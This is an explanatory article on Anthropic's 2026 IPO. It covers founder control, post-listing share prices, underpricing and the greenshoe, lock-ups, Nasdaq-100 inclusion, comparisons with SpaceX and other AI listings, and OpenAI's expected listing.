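In both companies, a founder who sold enough shares would eventually lose control, but Anthropic's founders would keep it because the Class F share retains its 50.1% whatever else they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which they can do without losing control. The disadvantage for other shareholders is that the founders could end up controlling the company with little money at stake in it. The seven already own only about 13% of it between them.

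Large investors have long objected to unequal votes, but companies with strong demand for their shares can often insist on them. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that unequal votes improve performance, because the founders of the most promising companies are also the most able to demand control.

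Alibaba is the closest precedent for Anthropic's trust, because its managers kept control through the right to choose directors. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of about 30 senior people, could nominate a majority of the board. Shareholders voted on the nominees, but if they rejected one, the partnership could appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Removing the partnership's rights required 95% of the votes cast. The Hong Kong exchange would not accept this arrangement, so Alibaba listed in New York. Alibaba's shareholders could vote on every director, whereas Anthropic's have no vote on the four directors the trust chooses.

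Visa's former owners, its member banks, kept shares that could vote only on a few major decisions, such as a merger or leaving the payments business. Visa's charter stopped any single investor from buying more than 15% of the public shares. General Motors gave each common share one vote. The Treasury was still its largest shareholder but had promised to vote only on major matters, such as the choice of directors. The retirees' health trust had to vote its shares in the same proportions as everyone else.

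## How the shares traded afterwards

Anthropic's shares closed below their $83 IPO price on their fourth trading day, then gained more than 50% over the next seven. They closed at a record of about $126 on 4 December 2026.

| Date | Closing price | Compared with IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November (first day) | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| 20 November | $88.91 | 7% higher |
| 24 November | $81.91 | 1% lower |
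| 30 November | $106.45 | 28% higher |
| 3 December | $121.04 | 46% higher |
| 4 December | About $126 | About 52% higher |

The 3 December price comes from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The last figure includes the next day's gain of just over 4%, reported in trend's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026).

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50. They touched $115.10 but were about 13% below the opening price within half an hour, according to 罗 (2026), in *Anthropic跌近7%，上市首日开盘涨34%后回吐半数涨幅*. US indexes also fell to seven-month lows that day (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On 20 November the Nasdaq lost another 1,261 points, and the S&P 500 and the Dow joined it in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak (Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*).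 Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% that day.

Technology stocks rallied on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia rose more than 31% on the return of Jensen Huang, but Anthropic slipped. Investors sold AI stocks again the next day, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026), and Anthropic closed below $83 for the first time. 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026) partly attributes the market's mood that day to safety worries, after reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed some unreleased models could be released safely. Anthropic's low that week was $73.85, 11% below the IPO price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

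Gains in the wider market account for little of the recovery. Between 24 and 30 November the Nasdaq Composite rose 3% and Anthropic rose 30%. On 4 December Anthropic gained while the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.6%, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. Some investors may have seen a rival's trouble as good news for Anthropic. Because so few of the company's shares were available to trade, a small number of such buyers could have moved the price.

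At $126 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.65 trillion undiluted, slightly more than Meta. Its fully diluted value was almost $2.3 trillion, above the $2 trillion that had seemed unattainable in October. Buyers at $126 need Anthropic to earn about 50% more profit than buyers at $83 needed.

SpaceX started much better, with its shares rising 19% on their first day, from $135 to $160.95, and reaching $192.50 on their second, when its value passed $2.5 trillion (杨, in *SpaceX收涨20%！IPO募资总额升至857亿美元，“绿鞋”超额配售落定*). On 5 August SpaceX published its first results as a public company, with higher spending than investors had expected, and the shares lost more than 13%, or $225 billion of market value, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评*. The company was then worth less than $1.5 trillion, which implies a share price of about $115 or lower, well below the IPO price.

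By 19 November SpaceX's value had recovered to about $1.95 trillion, ABC News reported. That is about $150 a share, 11% above the IPO price but more than 20% below the second day's close. The shares lost 5.7% on 24 November and gained more than 3% on 30 November, when 钛媒体 reported that SpaceX was close to merging with Tesla, Elon Musk's car company.

### Money left on the table

The "money left on the table" in an IPO is the first-day gain per share multiplied by the number of shares sold. For Anthropic's base offering, it is $14.17 × 980 million shares, or $13.9 billion.

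| IPO | IPO price | First close | First-day return | Money left on the table (base offering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 2026 | $135 | $160.95 | 19.2% | $14.4 billion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $83 | $97.17 | 17.1% | $13.9 billion |
| Alibaba, 2014 | $68 | $93.89 | 38.1% | $8.3 billion |
| Visa, 2008 | $44 | $56.50 | 28.4% | $5.1 billion |
| General Motors, 2010 | $33 | $34.19 | 3.6% | $0.6 billion |
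| Facebook, 2012 | $38 | $38.23 | 0.6% | $0.1 billion |

SpaceX and Anthropic gave up more money by pricing their IPO shares below the first-day closing price than any earlier company had in a US IPO, but only because they sold so much stock. Their first-day returns were close to the average for US IPOs since 1980, which is about 19% according to Jay Ritter's records. Alibaba and Visa sold their shares at a much larger percentage discount.

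Had the IPO shares been sold at their first-day closing prices, nearly all of the extra money at Anthropic and SpaceX would have gone to the companies themselves. At Alibaba, much of it would have gone to existing owners such as Yahoo, which sold 140 million Alibaba shares for $3.6 billion less than they were worth at the first close.

The result also depends heavily on which day's price is used. Anthropic charged $5.8 billion too little measured against the second day's close, $1.1 billion too much against the close on 24 November, and $37 billion too little against the price on 3 December. Researchers use the first day's close because it is the earliest price set by a full day of public trading, but for a stock this volatile it is only a rough guide to what investors would have paid for 980 million shares.

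### Why companies accept a low price

One explanation is that banks set IPO prices too low because they benefit from it. Anthropic paid its banks about 56 cents a share in the base offering, or about 0.7% of the price. If the banks had sold the shares for $10 more each, their investing clients would have paid almost $10 billion more to Anthropic, but the banks' fees would have risen by only about $66 million. Those clients trade through the same banks all year, so a bank can easily gain more from pleasing them than from a slightly higher fee.

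In *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* (2002), Tim Loughran and Ritter offered an explanation for why companies accept this loss. Founders usually learn about it just as they learn they are richer than they expected, and the gain is much larger than the loss. Between the middle of the price range and the first close, each Anthropic founder's stake of about 240 million shares rose in value by about $5.6 billion, while their part of the money left on the table was about $250 million.

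The other explanation is that investors need a discount because they take a risk and often know less than other buyers. Kevin Rock set out the argument in *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986). Suppose two companies each sell shares at $10. One company's shares are worth $12 and the other's $8, but only expert investors can tell which, and they order only the good shares. An ordinary investor who orders 100 of each might get just 20 of the good ones, because the experts want them too, and all 100 of the bad ones. The investor gains $40 on the good shares and loses $200 on the bad ones, even though $10 was the right price on average. To break even, the investor would need both companies to charge about $8.67, so companies that want ordinary investors to keep buying have to sell at a discount.

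Facebook's IPO fits this account well. Some individual investors received far more shares than they had expected, which was a warning sign, and the price soon fell. In Anthropic's IPO, individuals received only a small part of what they ordered, and those who kept their shares had large gains two weeks later.

A related argument is that banks underprice shares to reward institutions for revealing what they think a company is worth. A fund that values a company at $100 a share has no reason to say so if the bank will then charge $100. When orders are strong, the bank therefore raises the price only part of the way, leaving a gain for the investors who revealed their interest. If this is right, IPOs priced above their range should have the largest first-day gains. In Ritter's data they do, returning roughly 50% on average, compared with about 11% for IPOs priced within the range and 3% for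 those priced below it.

By that standard, Anthropic's 17% first-day gain was small for an IPO priced above its range. The falling market probably explains part of this, and large, well-known companies usually have smaller first-day gains than obscure ones.

Anthropic's trading supports the risk explanation slightly more than the other. In eleven trading days the shares traded as low as $73.85 and closed as high as about $126, so anyone who agreed to pay $83 took a real risk, and a $14 discount is modest by comparison. SpaceX also chose a single price before its roadshow and still had a 19% return, so the discount can't be only a reward for what investors reveal while the banks collect orders. But neither point rules out that the banks were also looking after their clients, and the two motives would usually lead to the same price.

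### The dispute over the greenshoe

The banks bought all 147 million extra shares available under Anthropic's greenshoe after one day of trading, although they had 30 days to decide. This raised $12.2 billion for the company, but Carsten Hesse of the bank Berenberg said in a report quoted by EconoTimes that the early purchase meant investors were "losing an important potential source of buying support".

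The timing supports the critics. The greenshoe would have protected the banks against a rising price for the full 30 days, so they could have waited at little risk. The price fell below $83 two trading days after the closing. If the banks had covered the whole position at the 24 November close, they would have bought about $12 billion of shares when investors most wanted the buying.

The usual defence of the early decision is that banks commonly use a greenshoe early when a stock trades above its IPO price. SpaceX's banks also used theirs in full on the second trading day, and Alibaba's did so within days. Anthropic's shares were down almost 7%, at about $90.50, before the market opened on 20 November, according to 罗. Buying 147 million shares at that price would still have cost the banks $1.1 billion more than taking them from Anthropic. Deciding early also let Anthropic deliver all 1,127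 million shares at one closing.

The comparison with SpaceX is limited because SpaceX's shares were up more than 40% when its banks took the extra shares, while Anthropic's were falling. It is unclear what Anthropic's banks gained by acting so quickly, since they earned no fee on the extra shares and gave up a possible profit if the price dropped. Anthropic gained the most because it was now certain to receive the $12.2 billion. The banks were working for Anthropic, so their decision was reasonable, but buyers who had counted on a month in which the banks might support the price had reason to be disappointed.

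The support would also have been more limited than some of the complaints implied. The banks could buy shares from Anthropic at $83, so they had no reason to pay more in the market and would not have slowed the fall from $111.50 to $88.91. They could have helped only on the few days when the price was below $83.

When Facebook went public in 2012, its banks, also led by Morgan Stanley, supported the price by buying heavily near $38 on the first day. The shares closed at $38.23, then fell 11% on the next trading day. The buying gave investors one more day to sell near the IPO price, at the expense of whoever bought from them. Anthropic's shares recovered without such support, but this did not help investors who had already sold at $74.

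### One year and five years later

Two weeks of trading is little evidence of whether an IPO was a good investment. The older large IPOs have traded for much longer, and among them a strong first day was a poor predictor of later performance.

The returns below start from the first closing price, which most investors could have paid, and exclude dividends. Returns for individual companies are approximate.

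| IPO | First year | S&P 500, same year | First five years | S&P 500, same five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, 2008 | −5% | −40% | +180% | +19% |
| General Motors, 2010 | −35% | +2% | +5% | +74% |
| Facebook, 2012 | −31% | +29% | +285% | +83% |
| Alibaba, 2014 | −30% | −3% | +90% | +50% |

All four stocks fell in their first year, and three of them did much worse than the market. Visa fell only slightly, a very good result for a year that included the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. After five years, three of the four had beaten the market, and Facebook had the best return despite having the weakest first day.

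Investors who received shares at the IPO price did better than those who bought at the first day's closing price when the first-day gain was large. After a year, investors who paid the IPO price had made about 23% on Visa and lost about 3% on Alibaba. At Facebook and General Motors, where the shares rose little on the first day, the two groups had almost the same losses.

Five years is also too short to judge how an IPO's shares have performed. Alibaba's shares reached about $300 in 2020, then fell sharply as the Chinese government tightened its control of technology companies. In September 2024, ten years after the IPO, they traded slightly below their first closing price, while the S&P 500 had almost tripled.

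Research on larger groups of IPOs is less encouraging than these four cases. Ritter's *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991) followed 1,526 US companies that went public between 1975 and 1984. They returned an average of 34% in the three years after their first day's close, compared with 62% for similar companies already listed. Loughran and Ritter's *The New Issues Puzzle* (1995) found that companies that went public between 1970 and 1990 returned about 5% a year over the following five years, compared with 12% for listed companies of similar size.

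Ritter's explanation for the poor returns is that companies tend to go public when investors are unusually optimistic about them. Alon Brav and Paul Gompers wrote in 1997 that most of the poor returns came from small companies without venture capital backing. They argued that the IPOs themselves were not the cause, because small, highly priced companies did badly whether or not they had recently gone public. In Ritter's later figures, companies with at least $100 million in annual sales before their IPO have roughly kept pace with comparable stocks.

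That result should give Anthropic's shareholders a little comfort, since the company's sales are many times $100 million. But almost all the companies in these studies were tiny by comparison, and only three IPOs have valued a company above $1 trillion, counting Saudi Aramco's, which is too few to draw strong conclusions from. The price investors pay matters more. Facebook's revenue grew more than tenfold after its IPO, which justified a high starting price. General Motors looked cheap and still trailed the market, because its profits did not grow nearly as fast as those of other large companies.

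### When insiders can sell

The next test for Anthropic's share price will come when many more shareholders can sell. The public bought only about 8.5% of the company's existing shares in the IPO, and founders, employees and early investors own most of the rest.

A standard lock-up of 180 days, counted from the pricing on 18 November, would end on 17 May 2027. SpaceX's large release of shares on 8 December also comes 180 days after its pricing. Many companies let some holders sell earlier, often after the first quarterly results, so the dates can differ between Anthropic shareholders.

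The seven suppliers in the private placement signed no lock-up, but federal rules generally require them to wait six months before reselling their shares publicly. For shares issued on 20 November, the wait ends on 20 May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic registers them for sale. If Anthropic's insiders have standard lock-ups, 313 million supplier shares and a much larger number of insider shares could reach the market in the same week.

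Prices usually fall a little when a lock-up ends. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) and found an average drop of 1.5% over the three days around the end date. Trading volume rose by about 40% and stayed higher. Investors know these dates in advance, so in theory the price should already allow for the extra shares.

When about 270 million Facebook shares became free to sell in August 2012, the price fell 6% in a day. In November, about 800 million more became free to sell and the price rose almost 13%, apparently because investors had feared heavy selling that did not happen. Anthropic's founders need to sell very little to become extremely rich, but thousands of employees have much of their wealth in its stock, and many will reasonably want to sell some of it.

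### Joining the indexes

Funds that copy the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, will have to buy Anthropic's shares before that extra supply arrives. Anthropic joins the index before trading opens on 21 December. MarketWatch notes that new companies used to wait months for a place, but some index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX's IPO, and Nasdaq now requires only 15 trading days. Anthropic reaches that number on 10 December, but it joins slightly later because Nasdaq combined its entry with the annual reshuffle of the index.

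Funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 are expected to buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares as the company joins the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Invesco QQQ alone would buy about $4.5 billion. At the 3 December price, $6 billion would buy about 50 million shares, or 4.4% of those sold in the IPO. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow the index, so the purchases would equal less than 1% of those assets. That is a small proportion for a company worth about as much as Meta, probably because so few of Anthropic's shares are available.

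That much buying could still affect the price, but other investors know about it in advance. Nasdaq made its announcement on the evening of 3 December, after most of the rise. Traders who knew the 15-day rule could have bought earlier, hoping to sell to the index funds later. If many did, the price may not rise on 21 December, and it could fall once the funds finish buying.

The S&P 500 matters more because far more money follows it. It has traditionally required companies to trade for at least 12 months before joining, which would make Anthropic eligible in November 2027 at the earliest. It has also required a profit under standard accounting rules, both in the latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. Anthropic's large net loss in 2026 came mostly from its convertible notes, but such losses still count. Visa waited 21 months to join the S&P 500 and Facebook waited 19, although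 both were profitable.

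## Whether Anthropic is the first AI company of this scale to go public

News reports also called Anthropic's IPO a first for artificial intelligence, but they differed on what kind of first. The Reuters report in AsiaOne described Anthropic as the "first major frontier artificial-intelligence model developer" to hold an IPO. An Associated Press report, Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026), called it the "first major artificial intelligence lab" to become a publicly traded company. Another description is the first fully AI-focused company of this scale to go public. In June, without a qualifier such as "major", the technology site Techzine had announced the "first IPO of an AI model developer".

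These claims compare Anthropic with different groups of companies. Reuters compared it with other companies that build the most capable general models. The Associated Press compared it with other AI labs, a term that usually means organizations set up mainly to research and build AI. The third version covers any company about as large as Anthropic whose whole business is AI, including chipmakers and data centre operators. Techzine's version covers every model developer, however small, so a single earlier listing by a model developer anywhere in the world disproves it.

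### Earlier AI listings

Two Chinese model developers had already gone public when Techzine made its claim. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 after raising HK$4.35 billion, or about $560 million. MiniMax, which makes models and consumer apps based on them, followed a day later and raised about $620 million.

| Company | Began trading | Exchange | Base offering | Main business | Revenue from AI |
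|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | Nasdaq | $1.5 billion | Renting out AI computing | Nearly all |
| Zhipu | January 2026 | Hong Kong | $0.56 billion | AI models | Nearly all |
| MiniMax | January 2026 | Hong Kong | $0.62 billion | AI models and apps | Nearly all |
| Cerebras | May 2026 | Nasdaq | $5.6 billion | AI chips and computing | Nearly all |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | Nasdaq | $75.0 billion | Satellite internet, rockets, AI | 17% in 2025 |
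| SK Hynix | July 2026 | Nasdaq (already in Seoul) | $26.5 billion | Memory chips | No separate figure |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Nasdaq | $81.3 billion | AI models | Nearly all |

Zhipu and MiniMax together raised less than 2% as much as Anthropic, and their businesses were even smaller relative to Anthropic's. MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was about $53 million. Anthropic brought in that much revenue roughly every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

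CoreWeave and Cerebras are as focused on AI as Anthropic is, but they supply the companies that build models. CoreWeave's largest customer, Microsoft, accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024. Demand for CoreWeave's IPO was much weaker than for Anthropic's. CoreWeave had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, but sold 37.5 million at $40. Demand for Cerebras's IPO a year later was far stronger, but Anthropic still raised more than 14 times as much as Cerebras.

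SK Hynix is harder to classify as an AI company. It is a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type of DRAM (a computer's working memory) that AI chips need, which made up more than 40% of its DRAM revenue at the end of 2024. But it also sells memory for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. In any case, its Nasdaq listing was not an IPO.

Companies were going public as AI businesses before chatbots became popular. SenseTime, a Chinese company then known mainly for facial recognition, raised about $740 million in Hong Kong in December 2021. The marketing agency Brafton counted Anthropic as the third AI-focused company to file for an IPO, after SpaceX and Cerebras, but its count omits CoreWeave and Chinese companies such as SenseTime.

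### How much of SpaceX was AI

SpaceX is the only company in the table that comes close to Anthropic in size, so the third version of the claim depends on whether SpaceX was also fully AI-focused. SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 2 February 2026, four months before its IPO. xAI makes the Grok models and had taken over the social network X in 2025. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value.

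The revenue figures below come from Tunguz, a venture capitalist who analyzed SpaceX's filing. The other figures come from SpaceX's prospectus. Connectivity is mostly Starlink, the satellite internet service.

| | Space | Connectivity | AI | AI's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $11.4 billion | $3.2 billion | 17% |
| Operating result, 2025 | $0.7 billion loss | $4.4 billion profit | $6.4 billion loss | – |
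| Capital spending, 2025 | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion | $12.7 billion | 61% |
| Capital spending, January to March 2026 | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion | 76% |

SpaceX earned most of its money from satellite internet and spent most of its capital on AI. It lost about $2.6 billion in 2025, but would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion without the AI business.

Even the 17% overstates how much SpaceX earned from its models, because the AI business includes X's advertising and subscriptions. About 550 million people used X or Grok each month in early 2026, but only 117 million used Grok's AI features. Of the 6.3 million paying subscribers, 4.4 million had an X subscription and 1.9 million paid for Grok itself.

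The planned use of the IPO money is a less precise measure. SpaceX expected to receive $74.4 billion after fees and expenses, and the prospectus summary names AI computing first among its purposes, ahead of launch facilities, rockets and satellites. The summary does not list an amount for each, and according to Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Registration filing summary*, management kept considerable freedom over how to spend the money. If SpaceX spent it in the same proportions as its capital budget in early 2026, about $57 billion would go to AI.

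Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that SpaceX was asking the public to value it primarily as an AI company. Seven of the 12 growth strategies in the filing concerned AI, as did 93% of the $28.5 trillion in annual sales that SpaceX considered its potential market. This is useful evidence of how SpaceX wanted investors to see it, but only weak evidence that it was primarily an AI company. SpaceX put the AI part of that market at $26.5 trillion, which is not far below the annual output of the whole US economy. Musk's pay also depended on much more than AI. He was to receive a billion shares only if SpaceX reached certain market values and established a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million shares depended on market value and on building data centres in space.

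SpaceX's revenue was also about to shift towards AI, largely because of Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its data centres, though either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year, almost as much as the combined revenue of SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses in 2025. Adding a full year of those payments to SpaceX's 2025 revenue would raise the AI share from 17% to 54%. Most of that AI revenue would come from renting computing power to a competitor, a business more like CoreWeave's than Anthropic's.

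### Which wording holds

The third version holds because SpaceX was large enough but not fully AI-focused by any of these measures, while CoreWeave and Cerebras were fully AI-focused but far smaller. Without the word "fully", the claim that Anthropic is the first AI company of this scale is open to dispute, since SpaceX was already mainly an AI company by capital spending. The writer Parekh counts SpaceX's IPO as the first "mega-AI IPO" and Anthropic's as the second, which is reasonable if companies are classified by how they spend money rather than how they earn it.

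The Associated Press wording also holds, as long as it keeps the word "major", which excludes Zhipu and MiniMax. xAI was arguably a major AI lab too, but it reached the stock market as part of SpaceX and never listed its own shares. Similarly, DeepMind, a leading AI lab, has belonged to a listed company since Google bought it in 2014.

Reuters' wording needs a qualifier because a frontier model developer can also have other businesses. SpaceX described Grok as "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" in its prospectus. In *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*, Ortutay and Condon (2026) named SpaceX among Anthropic's competitors because of its AI business. If Grok counts as a frontier model, SpaceX was a frontier model developer when it held its IPO in June. Reuters would have been right to call Anthropic the first major company to hold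 an IPO with frontier model development as its *main* business.

Excluding xAI because Grok was not good enough, or because the company was not successful enough, would make the claim depend on a judgment about model quality that could change with the next release. A company's main business is easier to check and changes more slowly.

Techzine's unqualified version is simply wrong.

### What investors could buy before November 2026

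The distinction matters because a share in a mixed company is mostly a stake in its other businesses. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and later funding rounds have probably reduced that. The full 27% would have been worth about $230 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion in November, so $100 of its stock included at most about $6 of OpenAI. The rest was office software, cloud computing and Microsoft's other businesses.

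Amazon and Google offered similar indirect stakes in Anthropic, and Google also developed its own Gemini models. Both were safer investments than a model developer because their other businesses would survive if AI fell short of expectations. Because of those other businesses, however, an investor who correctly predicted Anthropic's success could not gain very much by buying Amazon.

From June, SpaceX stock offered a larger stake in an AI developer. At the February merger's valuations, $100 of SpaceX stock included about $20 of xAI, though the buyer also had to pay SpaceX's price for its rocket and satellite businesses. Someone who wanted only a model developer could buy Zhipu or MiniMax, but both are much smaller Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong, and some American brokers don't offer stocks listed there.

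Most people could not buy shares in private companies, because US rules generally limit those sales to institutions and wealthier individuals, such as those earning more than $200,000 a year. A few listed funds got around this by buying private shares and letting anyone trade shares in the fund. One of them, Destiny Tech100, held stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI. In April 2024, soon after it listed in New York, its shares traded at more than ten times the value of its assets, which shows how badly some people wanted an investment they could not otherwise make.

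Anthropic's IPO let investors buy shares in a leading model developer directly, at a price they could compare with its published accounts. Those accounts may prove as valuable as the shares, because after a few years of reporting they will let outsiders judge whether selling access to frontier models is a good business. Outsiders can't judge this from SpaceX's AI figures, which include a social network, or from Google's results, which include a very profitable search engine.

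Some of the demand for Anthropic's shares may have come from a lack of alternatives. In November, Anthropic was the only large American company devoted to frontier models that investors could buy on the stock market. OpenAI could become the second if it goes public.

### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI had not gone public by early December 2026, and Reuters expected it to seek a listing as early as 2027. In November it was raising $30 billion in what Dina described as probably its last private round before an IPO. The chip manufacturer TSMC, a new Anthropic shareholder, planned to invest up to $1 billion across the two companies, half of which went to Anthropic.

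OpenAI's latest target for its private valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That was lower than an earlier target but 47% above the March valuation. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, so the target was about 25 times its annualized revenue.

Investors can use Anthropic's IPO to judge OpenAI's target valuation. Anthropic's multiple of 18.5 at the IPO price would value OpenAI at about $925 billion, a quarter less than its target. Two weeks later, on 4 December, Anthropic's share price of about $126 valued it at around 28 times its October run rate. That multiple would value OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, slightly more than its target.

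But the second comparison is too favorable to OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate has probably risen since October, which would lower its current multiple. If it had grown another $10 billion by the end of November, the multiple would be about 25, the same as OpenAI's. Investors normally pay a lower multiple for slower growth, and OpenAI's run rate had not grown in two months. Its revenue for the quarter was also almost 20% below its own projections.

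OpenAI also loses much more money. In the latest quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion, and an operating loss 24 times as large. That implies a loss of about $13.6 billion, or $1.36 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about three cents at Anthropic. EconoTimes cautions that the two companies' accounting differs, but ordinary accounting choices are unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI more often buys its own chips and servers, while Anthropic rents more of its computing power. OpenAI would probably need more capital from investors before it made a profit, although it would own more equipment in return.

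OpenAI's best argument for a higher price is its lead among consumers. Anthropic had 55% of business spending on language model APIs, nearly twice OpenAI's share. But businesses can switch models fairly easily, and a popular consumer product can also earn money from advertising, as Facebook did after its IPO.

Going public second has advantages. TechFinitive's *Anthropic’s IPO is a milestone for AI* quotes PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, who said after Anthropic filed confidentially in June that OpenAI had a "free option" to see how institutions reacted to a frontier lab's audited accounts before setting its own price. He was largely right, because OpenAI has since seen how much stock investors will buy in a loss-making lab and how sharply its share price can swing.

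The option has a drawback for OpenAI, because fund managers can now compare its accounts with Anthropic's, which are better on revenue and losses. Before November, OpenAI could argue that no listed company was similar enough to judge it by. Many of the same funds have also just invested heavily in Anthropic and may want to limit how much of their money depends on AI models.

OpenAI would have to sell more than 6.5% of its fully diluted shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation to break the IPO record for money raised. Anthropic sold 5.4% of its fully diluted shares. If OpenAI also sold 5.4%, it would raise about $68 billion and rank third, behind Anthropic and SpaceX.
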